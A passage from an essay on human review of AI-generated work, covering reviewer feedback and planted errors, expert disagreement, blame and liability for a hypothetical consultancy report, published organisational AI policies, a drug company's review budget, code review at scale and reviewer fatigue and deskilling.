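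People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied. Human–AI teams that received both explanations and feedback on the outcome tended to beat the better of the human and the AI working alone, while teams that received explanations without feedback tended to do worse. This compares different studies, so something other than the feedback may explain the difference. Many real reviewers get little feedback, because the errors they miss may never come to light.

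Feedback can also offset the tendency to miss rare errors. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in images with known answers and told participants after each of these whether they had been right. A fifth of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images showed them, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Planted errors could therefore keep reviewers alert as well as test them, but would also lead to some unnecessary corrections.

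Another remedy in the same experiment caused fewer extra false alarms. Some participants gave a probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers used the images with known answers to measure how far these estimates were too low, then adjusted the estimates for the other images. Groups of nine that answered yes or no missed about 28 per cent of the cancerous cells, while groups with adjusted probabilities missed about 9 per cent. False alarms rose only to around 3 per cent.

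Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer where it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers identified the range in which the AI's advice did more harm than good. They estimated that hiding the advice there would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent, assuming the clinicians would then have answered as they did when working alone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that suppressing weak predictions can improve the joint result.

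The usual practice is to send a person the cases the AI is unsure about, often with its best guess attached. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, and the AI was wrong in 76 of them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right but did not noticeably help when it was wrong. Sending uncertain cases to people still makes sense, but it is better not to show them the AI's guess.

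Small burdens also affect how many errors people catch. Half of Beck's participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they let more errors through than those who could just click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Reviewers will probably approve more output if they have to write a long justification for every objection and nothing for an approval.

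Checking more of the work also helps, at least when the reviewer is an AI. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts against company accounts. It caught 32 per cent of the defective drafts when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48 per cent with three lines, and all of them with nine. Unlike AI reviewers, people get tired, so it is less certain that an analyst with a hundred drafts to read would improve as steadily by checking more.

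### Where reviewers cannot agree

All these tests need a right answer. Much professional work, such as a recommendation to close a factory or a proposal for a research project, has none that anyone can look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts agree on work of this kind. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

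Before discussing two proposals, researchers agreed with colleagues about which was better 53 per cent of the time, little more than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, reaching 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had seen a clear difference in quality, and estimated that another expert would agree with the researcher's choice on 77 per cent of them. The best AI model matched the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time.

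Ten people in one young field are a small sample, and researchers in an older field might agree more. It emerged in discussion that some of the disagreement came from misread proposals, which a reviewer can correct. The rest came from different views about which methods would work. An organisation cannot plant errors in work like this or calculate a detection rate, and disagreement between two reviewers does not show that either has made a mistake. A careful reader could have caught every invented reference in Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties, but two well-qualified readers might have disagreed about its recommendations.

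## What naming a responsible person achieves, and the case against it

A reviewer may be worth having even if she finds few errors, or if nobody can tell whether her judgements are right, because she can answer for the work afterwards. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on what she could have done to prevent or correct any faults.

Suppose a consultancy uses an AI system to write a 60-page report for an EU town council that is considering selling its bus depot. A junior analyst has ten minutes to approve the report, or ten seconds a page. She approves it, and her name goes on the cover. On page 41, the AI has treated land the council only leases as land it owns. The council agrees to sell the land and has to pay the buyer €900,000 to get out of the contract.

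### What the council gains from her name

Naming a responsible person gives the council someone to question. *Humans in the Loop* points out that people can give reasons for their decisions, though scholars dispute how many of those reasons are made up afterwards. The analyst cannot explain page 41 because she never read it, but she can tell the council about the ten minutes, which it could not have learned from the report.

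Naming her may also make her more careful, since she could lose her job. But the threat can only affect what is within her control, and she cannot read 60 pages properly in ten minutes.

She could not pay €900,000 herself, but in most legal systems an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, note that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be an employee, which makes this rule hard to apply when software makes a mistake on its own. If the analyst was careless, the council has a claim against the firm under this rule. It probably has other claims, for breach of contract or for the firm's own carelessness in giving her only ten minutes.

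Naming a responsible person is most valuable before any harm occurs, because it gives that person a reason to refuse bad work. An engineer who could lose her licence has a reason to withhold her seal, and the builder can't start without it. The analyst has a similar reason but may not have the power to stop a report, because the partner in charge can ask a colleague to approve it instead.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in disaster response, lists four gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see in responsibility for AI. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision morally, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The paper treats these as separate problems, and the analyst's signature solves only the first.

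### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level. A reading from another tank misled the operators, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

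Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software had misidentified her, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts.

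The analyst is in much the same position. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that blame tends to fall on someone like her because the nearest person is often the easiest to sue, and her failure to step in is the easiest cause to see. The partner's decision to set the ten-minute limit is harder to see as a cause because it was made long before anything went wrong.

Her review may even have made no difference. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calculates how much an operator contributes to a result. If the automated system is so much better than she is that she should always follow it, her causal responsibility is zero, though the law may still hold her fully responsible.

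Some invented numbers show how this could happen to the analyst. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 reports contain a serious error. Spending ten minutes on each report, she becomes suspicious of 10 of these and of 95 sound ones. Holding back a report for a proper check costs the firm €6,000, so checking all 105 costs €630,000. If a bad report costs the firm only €50,000, because contracts she did not write limit what it must pay, the checks save €500,000, and the firm does better if she approves even the reports she suspects. If each bad report cost the firm €900,000, the same checks would save €9 million. Whether the firm gains from acting on her suspicions therefore depends on how much of the loss its contracts make it bear.

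Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She also describes how operators escaped blame after a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. The case suggests investigating before blaming anyone, but it is not a reason to stop naming a responsible person.

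A person with little control can still misuse it. Video showed the Uber safety driver looking down shortly before the crash. If the analyst approved the report after one minute, or noticed the mistake and kept quiet, she is at fault for that. Otherwise Elish's objection seems right about the analyst, but it doesn't apply to the partner, who could have given her a day to check the report.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

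In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidelines. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make matters worse, because they reassure the public about faulty systems and shift blame from the officials who bought the systems to the staff who use them.

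In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green finds this circular, because the estimate can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

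His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

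Green adds that even a perfect overseer would not justify a system that nobody should use. If police face recognition is an unacceptable form of surveillance, correcting its mistakes makes that surveillance more effective.

The evidence on the first step is more mixed than Green allows. In the knee study and in Michigan's fraud cases, the results were much more accurate when a person took part than when the machine worked alone. His claim that oversight makes bad systems acceptable rests on examples, and nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their software if they had been unable to promise a human check. The claim is convincing for *Loomis*, because the court's approval depended on the judges' discretion.

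Green also wants to keep people involved. He would make an agency explain in writing why it needs the algorithm and show by experiment, first with lay people and then with its own staff, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the algorithm before the agency could begin using it.

A consultancy needs no public vote, but the demand for evidence still applies to it. If the firm has never tested whether an analyst can find errors in ten minutes, it has no grounds for the confidence that her name on the cover gives the council. The council might have checked the lease itself if the cover had said that nobody had read the report.

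### How much a firm can pledge

The named person's signature costs the firm almost nothing, so firms with and without skilled reviewers can both provide one. A promise to pay if the report is wrong is more informative, because a firm without skilled reviewers will have to pay more often. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large such a promise can be before courts refuse to enforce it. The model covers damages that a firm pledges by contract, not fines on reviewers.

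The first step is the size of the pledge. If the client can prove only half of all failures, the firm must pledge twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. The required multiple of the loss is therefore

1 ÷ (*p* × (1 − *s*)).

Here *p* is the basic chance of proving a failure, and *s* is the fraction by which that chance falls because the AI that checks the work shares an underlying model, and so some blind spots, with the AI that wrote it. With *p* at 0.85 and *s* at 0.4, the multiple is 1 ÷ (0.85 × 0.6), or about 1.96. Proof is never certain, so the multiple is always above one.

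The pledge is worthless beyond what the firm and its insurers can pay, and courts will not enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. American courts compare the sum with the loss, so Bauer sets it at one times the loss for them, which is never enough. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest.

Bauer's result depends on the assumption that an English court will treat keeping skilled reviewers as a legitimate interest only if such pledges could really show, in the case before it, that a firm has them. If they could, the court enforces four times the loss, a figure taken from a dispute over default interest on a loan. Otherwise it enforces only the loss.

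This makes the law depend on what people expect of it. Let *m* be the multiple that firms and clients expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which *m* is large enough for a pledge to work. The next expected multiple is

1 + 3 × *F*(*m*).

If people expect a multiple of 2, that is enough in 46 per cent of Bauer's cases, so the next value is 2.38, the one after is about 3.1, and the series rises to 4 and stays there. If they expect 1.6, that is enough in under 8 per cent of cases, so the next value is about 1.2, which is enough in none, and the series falls to 1. The tipping point between the two outcomes is about 1.77. Two countries with identical laws and firms could therefore end up with different limits only because people started with different expectations.

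A shortage of money can push the market over the tipping point. If insurers withdraw and firms can pay only 1.5 times the loss, firms cannot honour larger pledges, courts see no interest to protect, and the multiple falls towards one. In Bauer's example, if insurers stay out for three periods, the multiple does not recover when they return unless expectations shift a lot by chance.

Lean has checked the logical core of this argument, but it cannot check whether judges behave as it assumes. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. It would be unusual for a judge to ask whether a whole class of pledges works in the market, since judges mostly look at the contract in front of them. Bauer also concedes that a firm might avoid the rule on penalties by drafting the pledge as a price adjustment.

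The simpler idea behind the model still holds despite these doubts. A pledge affects the firm, which decides how much time the analyst gets, and it gives the council more information than her name does. But a pledge works only for failures the council can prove. The mistake about the lease is easy to prove, whereas a poor forecast of passenger numbers might just be bad luck. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) adds that liability can reveal whether a firm has kept its skills but cannot produce them, and that staff need to spend a larger share of their work practising as AI failures become rarer.

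### When nobody can tell who did what

Naming a responsible person may seem pointless if nobody can tell that person's work from the machine's. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) suggested that the law may need to treat human and machine contributions alike. By January 2026 they were arguing that no other principle would work.

Mukherjee and Chang start from AI research tools that choose their own sources and methods. The user reacts to a draft, the tool adapts to the reaction, and the user's next request reflects what the tool has just written. After many rounds, nobody can say where an idea began. Logs record what went in and came out, but not how the system arrived at it. Where reasonable records don't show who contributed what, Mukherjee and Chang would stop trying to find out. They would give rights to the person who organised and checked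 the work, including the right to be named as inventor, which would need a change in the law. They would place responsibility on the developers and firms best placed to control the risk, with lower liability for firms that test and monitor their systems well. For common, smaller harms, they suggest a fund that pays without proof of fault, like the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

Contributions are probably this hard to separate in some collaborations, but not in the depot report, which the AI wrote and the analyst approved. Dated sketches and chat logs can often separate contributions to an invention too. A rule for untraceable work gives people a reason not to keep such records, though Mukherjee and Chang partly address this problem by requiring reasonable records first.

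Their proposal works better for assigning responsibility than for assigning rights. A court can make the consultancy pay for page 41 without deciding who wrote it, much as a bakery pays for a bad loaf whichever baker made it. To assign rights, however, the law has to choose a person, and treating the contributions equally does not identify one. For copyright, Mukherjee and Chang would require the applicant to certify that a person had reviewed and approved the final work, but the ten-minute analyst could sign that certificate too.

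### Who else could answer

The table compares the people and organisations that might answer for the depot report.

| Who answers | Can explain page 41 | Can pay €900,000 | Can change the ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | No | No | No |
| The partner who set the limit | Only why nobody checked it | Perhaps part of it | Yes |
| The consultancy | Through its staff and records | Probably, unless the contract limits its liability | Yes |
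| The AI supplier | At most, how the system tends to err | Usually, but its contract may exclude this | No, though it designs what she sees |
| An insurer | No | Yes, if the policy covers AI | Indirectly, through its price and conditions |
| An independent auditor | Only if it tested such reports | Only for its own negligence | Indirectly, by reporting what it finds |

Making the firm liable provides money for compensation and gives the people who set deadlines a reason to lengthen them, which the analyst's signature cannot do. It is weaker as a personal deterrent, because a partner may treat compensation as a business cost, and the firm can still dismiss the analyst to show that it has acted. The sensible combination is for the firm to pay and the partner to sign. The council would then be able to question someone who made a real choice and had the power to hold the report back.

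Making the supplier liable could improve the software for every customer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove fault when AI causes harm, but it dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has not replaced it. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was negligent. It also makes companies disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to their property or data, whereas the council's loss is purely financial, so the council would have to rely on contract or ordinary negligence law.

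Contracts often stop such claims. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that limits on liability distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products cause, and proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. The argument for doing so is good where the product's design makes review difficult. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers of AI agents mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. The case against a supplier is weaker if its product linked every statement about land ownership to the deed but the analyst never had time to follow the links.

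Insurance pays when the firm cannot. An insurer that inspects its customers may insist on better checks, but one that does not only spreads the cost and may make the firm less careful. Cover has also become harder to rely on since exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) estimates that, at a fairly high level of model sharing, the exclusions reduce the number of combinations of professional work and country in which a pledge could still show a firm's competence from twelve to four, out of 24 studied.

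Of these arrangements, only an independent audit examines many reports before any of them causes a loss. An auditor could find that the firm's analysts approve nearly everything, which nobody can see from a single signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sampling the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, to look for rubber-stamping. If the firm claims that a second AI system checks the first, the auditor could test that too. Bauer cites one study in which two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and another that identified the families of 58 models with 94 per cent accuracy.

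An audit compensates nobody, though, and it can examine the wrong thing. The autopilot on Flight 447 was certified, but the certification covered the software and not how pilots would cope when it handed over control. In the abstract of *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof and colleagues therefore call on regulators to govern the whole arrangement of people and machines "rather than carelessly placing a human in the loop". An auditor who tested only the consultancy's AI system might well pass it. To assess the depot report, the auditor would have to test how well an analyst can review 60 pages in ten minutes.

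## How an organisation builds a review procedure

The consultancy that gave its analyst ten minutes to review 60 pages had a review policy, even if it was unwritten. Other organisations have published theirs. Most tell staff to check what AI produces, but they are much less clear about how thoroughly to check it and who can stop bad work.

### Four published policies

Australia's Department of Finance released the March and April 2026 versions of its staff guidance on AI under freedom of information law, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Staff must take a course before they use AI, and must register any new use that involves personal or classified information. OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, has a short AI policy for its journalists. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge for invented cases and described its AI policy in a letter that The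 Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes. The developers of the Linux operating system explain their rules in the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* and *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*.

| Organisation | What the person must do | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Finance | "Review all AI outputs" | How deeply, for how long, and with what record |
| OPB | See that AI material is "reviewed, verified, and approved" before publication | Whether one journalist may do all three |
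| Sullivan & Cromwell | "Trust nothing and verify everything" | How anyone would know that a lawyer had done so |
| Linux kernel | "Understand and … be able to defend everything you submit" | How much testing is enough, which each maintainer decides |

The Australian guidance is unclear about who is qualified to review. Staff need not disclose AI use in routine drafting if "a staff member" has reviewed and approved the result, but they must disclose it if no subject matter expert has reviewed the content. These rules conflict when someone who knows little about the subject approves a routine summary. Under the guidance, staff should also seek a second opinion if something "seems off", but this does little to help them catch mistakes that look right.

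Sullivan & Cromwell's policy was the strictest of the four. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm's rules required them to check its output independently. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that errors still got through the firm's internal review, and the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the list of them filled three pages. The firm tracked and verified who had finished the training, but a firm also needs evidence that lawyers follow the instructions they were given. Law360 reports that the firm is considering whether to strengthen its review.

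The Linux rule is the easiest to test, because a maintainer, one of the developers who decide what goes into the kernel, can ask the submitter to explain the code. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* similarly requires officials to be able to "explain, justify and take ownership" of their advice. LWN reports that in the 2025 debate before the Linux policy, the developer David Hildenbrand worried that contributors would pass his questions to the AI that wrote the patch. Current models would often answer well, so a written exchange is weaker evidence than it once was that the submitter understands the code, and a ten-minute call is a better test.

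The kernel developers agreed on these principles at a meeting in late 2025. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for them, offered to write them down but did not promise to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Enforcement depends on the maintainers, who may reject a patch outright, ask for more tests or put it at the back of the queue. The people who review the work can therefore refuse it, a power the Australian guidance does not clearly give anyone.

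### A drug company's quarter

Suppose a drug company that sells in Europe and the United States uses AI for four pieces of work in one quarter. Its chemists develop a slow-release tablet coating, which the company wants to patent. Its statisticians analyse a trial with 600 patients. The company publishes an article on its website, in five languages, about measuring blood pressure at home. Its marketing department makes a short film, also in five languages, about a non-prescription hay-fever spray.

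The company should list its outputs rather than its AI tools, because the same chatbot may draft a lunch invitation and a table of side effects. Making the list also uncovers work that people tend to forget. For example, the article and its translations count as five texts, because a translation can introduce an error that the original did not contain.

The organisation finds the rule that applies to each piece of work. A person must have conceived every claim in the patent. The trial's authors must be able to answer for the data. The article needs either a knowledgeable human reviewer or an AI label. The film needs the consent of the actress whose voice was cloned for the foreign versions, and viewers must be told that AI made those versions. Somebody has to keep these entries up to date, because some rules are local. White & Case (2026) cites a January 2026 order from a Florida circuit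 court that required parties to include an AI certification on any pleading, motion or proposed order.

**The company sets the depth of review by the possible harm.** It considers what the worst plausible error would do and whether it could undo the damage. A wrong safety table could put a dangerous drug on the market. The article could mislead somebody with dangerously high blood pressure, though the company could correct it within the hour. A bad patent claim would mainly cost the company money.

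For some work an organisation may prefer a ban. The Professional Liability Fund, which insures Oregon's lawyers, advises firms in its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) not to use general-purpose tools to generate legal citations. Most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing and images, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* reports that The New York Times forbids freelancers to submit anything that generative AI has produced or polished. A ban saves the work of review only if people obey it, and an editor can't easily tell whether they have. Earlier in the month of the warning to freelancers, a correction had revealed that an article by the newspaper's Canada bureau chief contained a quotation fabricated by AI.

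**The owner should know the subject, have the time and be able to refuse approval.** For the film, the company picks a manager from regulatory affairs, whose bonus doesn't depend on sales. The head of marketing would be a poor choice because she may not know whether the film's medical claims are true, and she wants it out before the pollen season. If the chief executive wants to overrule the manager, he has to do so in writing and becomes the owner.

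Time is the condition that organisations most often neglect. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that middle managers were already "super packed" when she had to ask them to take on AI governance as well. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must assign oversight explicitly, since it doesn't arise incidentally. The drug company should therefore reduce the owners' other work when it assigns them oversight.

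**The organisation chooses between full and sampled review.** The company checks every statement in the article because there are only 30. The trial analysis has 240 tables. The company recomputes the 20 that matter most, which cover whether the drug worked and who was harmed, and checks a random 60 of the rest. If all 60 are right, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than nine of the other 220 are wrong. It may accept that many errors in tables of patients' height and weight, but it could not in tables about deaths.

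Staff cannot review each of a chatbot's answers before users see it. Government Communications, the British government's communications service, requires human oversight in producing and reviewing a press release or poster, but for a chatbot it requires people to take part in configuring and testing it before it goes live. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows a chatbot to answer without prior review if it has clear safeguards, relies on verified material and has editors who monitor it regularly. This monitoring is essential because users will ask things that the testers did not think of, so testing before launch gives less assurance than reading each answer.

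Sampling can also reveal faults that are invisible in a single text. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, told the Reuters Institute that you can't tell from one translation whether a system uses male pronouns too often, but you can from 10,000. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* finds that newsroom policies stress human checking but are poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in outside companies' tools. An organisation needs someone who reviews the results in bulk and has the authority to change the tool.

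A useful record of a review names the reviewer, the version she reviewed and the source she compared it with, and notes what she changed and what she refused to approve. Corporate Compliance Insights discusses a law firm that showed a court its general policy on verification but no evidence that anyone had followed it. The firm also tried to blame a general counsel who had left, but the court held the firm jointly responsible with the lawyer named on the papers.

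Novak Druce Carroll recommends checking separately who the inventors are and whether the patent's technical description is right. The chemists know what they thought of, but they may be the least likely to notice an error in the AI's summary of their test results.

**Forbid AI changes after approval.** When the owner approves a file, the company's software computes a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one character. The website then refuses any file with a different code. The software company Clearbrief has a template for law firms that follows the same principle with citations. Staff repeat the check after each round of edits and again on the version ready for filing, log it, and only then does the partner sign. (Clearbrief sells the checking tool, so its enthusiasm for repeated checks is not surprising.)

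**Test the reviewers.** Each quarter the company uses planted errors to measure how much its reviewers catch in each kind of work.

### What the quarter costs

The hours below are invented, and an hour of anyone's time costs €100.

| Output | Owner | Review | Record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent on the coating, 12 claims | In-house patent lawyer, who can strike out a claim | She traces each claim to a person; a chemist who is not an inventor compares 16 experiments with the laboratory notebooks | Claim-by-claim list with dated notes and AI outputs | 40 hours, €4,000 |
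| Trial analysis, 240 tables | Lead statistician, who can withhold the results | A second statistician recomputes 20 tables without seeing the AI's program, and checks 60 others | Both programs and a list of differences | 200 hours, €20,000 |
| Article in five languages | Doctor in the medical department | She checks 30 statements against their sources; a fluent colleague checks each translation | Marked-up text and checksum | 14 hours, €1,400 |
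| Film in five languages | Regulatory affairs manager | She checks 12 health claims and watches every version | Signed consent, list of claims and checksum | 12 hours, €1,200, plus €3,000 to the actress for the use of her voice |

The total is 266 hours and €29,600. One employee could work that many hours in a quarter, but the work requires the expertise of a patent lawyer, a statistician, a doctor and a linguist. The trial analysis takes three-quarters of the time. If the company had divided the hours equally, the statisticians would have had about 66 hours, barely enough to recompute eleven tables.

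The review changes three of the four pieces of work. The lawyer strikes out a claim to a coating ingredient that the AI proposed and nobody tested. The doctor corrects an instruction about where to place the cuff. The second statistician's figures for serious side effects don't match the AI's, because the AI's program left out 14 patients who had no final measurement. Most of them had stopped taking the drug because it made them ill.

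Reading the AI's program might not have revealed the mistake, because the line that excluded those patients was short, tidy and correct for a different table. The second statistician found it because she wrote her own program from the trial plan and got a different answer. This took 120 hours, which looks like waste when the results agree, so a finance director will want to cut this work from the budget first.

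### When nobody can read all the code

Human review is under the most pressure in software. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

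At many software companies, a colleague traditionally reads each change before it enters the codebase. Suppose an engineer used to contribute 60 lines a day and a colleague could read 300 lines an hour. Reading a day's code took twelve minutes. With 45 times as much code, it would take nine hours. An organisation can write less code or leave some of it unread, and most companies that compete on speed will choose the latter.

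Tests can do part of the review. An engineer states what the program must do, for instance that no customer can see another customer's invoices, and a computer checks this thousands of times. This catches far more errors than reading the code does, as long as somebody thought of the right test. If the same AI writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and it can go unnoticed. A test written by the AI that left 14 patients out of the trial might well have confirmed that the table contained 586 people. People therefore need to write the most important tests, or at least approve what those tests check.

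Automated reviewers can also read each change. Some are conventional programs that look for known mistakes, and others are AI models that look for anything suspicious. The current Linux kernel policy describes a procedure for AI assistants that search for bugs. The assistant must try to demonstrate any non-trivial bug, usually with a small program that triggers it, and stop if the bug is not real. It must then write a fix, build it, check that it works, and drop it if it doesn't. It must state what it could not test. It may not send anything to the maintainers itself, so a person has to decide whether to submit the result.

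The maintainers explain that they waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Their procedure moves the burden of checking from the maintainer, who receives patches from many people, to the submitter, who has an AI to do much of the work. Other projects could easily copy this. In their guidelines, the maintainers also promise to examine a patch more closely the more of it a tool generated, and ask for the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code.

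People still need to approve designs. Before an AI writes a payment system, an engineer can decide which data it may read, what happens if the bank's computer doesn't respond, and which part of the program may move money. These decisions fit on a few pages, and a mistake in them can do much more damage than a mistake in a single line of code. The engineer can then read the small part that moves money and rely on tests to check the layout of the settings page. Software companies can also release a change to one per cent of users, watch for failures and reverse it. A drug company can't do that with a trial result, so it should be careful about copying software methods.

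An engineer who works this way can defend the design and the tests, but probably not every line, so it is doubtful that she can "defend everything", as the kernel developers require. Their rule is still reasonable for the kernel, because a mistake there can affect billions of devices and a patch is often small enough to understand. For an internal tool that schedules meetings, the effort of following the rule would outweigh the harm from the mistakes it prevented.

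There is less evidence on defects than on output. Anthropic's two figures measure how much code its engineers and Claude produced, not how often it failed. Google's DORA research programme surveyed almost 5,000 technology workers in 2025 and found that teams that used more AI released software faster but less stably, with more failed changes and rework. The survey shows only an association, and it is older than the current models, which are much better at finding their own mistakes. The kernel policy assumes that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it. Without waiting for better studies, a company can count its own failures per release before and after it stops reading every line.

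Some projects avoid the risk by refusing AI-generated contributions. The policy of QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, essentially bans contributions generated by language models. According to LWN, when a ban was proposed in the 2025 Linux debate, Mark Brown replied that people would use the tools silently whatever the rules were, so it was better to encourage them to be open. The policy released with Linux 7.0 called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the model's name and version (Linux kernel). Adding the line takes an honest contributor a few seconds, and it lets maintainers find the patches a model helped to write if that model later turns out to have a particular weakness.

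### Approvals in seconds

People can stop following a procedure even though its written version stays the same for years. The earliest sign is usually that reviews get faster. The doctor at the drug company needed about ten minutes for each statement in the first article. If, a year later, she approves 30 statements in six minutes, she has spent an average of twelve seconds on each, and the company's software can show this.

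A second measure is whether the reviewer opens the sources, which publishing software can record. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" and end up with an almost finished article. Managers should use these records to find out whether reviewers have too much work, because a reviewer who knows that the company counts clicks can click without reading.

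Many quick approvals happen because reviewers are tired. Sannuta Raghu, who runs AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, says staff now have to take a "fine-tooth comb" to copy they would once have published comfortably, and that this causes fatigue. Scroll has therefore limited how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review.

The drug company would need a similar limit. If AI let its statisticians draft five trial analyses next quarter, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, but the company's two statisticians have about 900 hours between them for all their work. Without a limit, the lead statistician would approve all five, and the signatures would not show that she had checked only one. The limit would require the company to hire reviewers or publish less, so the savings from AI would be smaller than the time saved on drafting suggests.

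The limit also helps when reviewers are away, because a company that keeps publishing at its usual rate while most of its reviewers are absent has in practice suspended its review. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike in December 2024, and that their union accused managers of using ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe pictures. The Guardian's management disputes the details.

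Records written afterwards are another sign. If the second statistician checks 60 tables over two weeks, the log entries should be spread over those two weeks. If all 60 appear between 17:40 and 17:48 on the last day of the quarter, in identical words, she may still have done the work, but the log no longer proves it. The remedy is to create the record automatically during the work, for example by saving her program and its output each time she runs it. If a form takes longer to fill in than the check takes to do, people will almost certainly fill it in later.

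### Reviewers who lose the skill

It is harder to notice that a reviewer has become worse at the job. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four endoscopy centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too, so AI may not explain the whole fall, but a loss of that size would matter to any hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

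People may also never acquire the skill. In an experiment for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer does. Some participants who asked the assistant for explanations did well, so how people use AI seems to matter.

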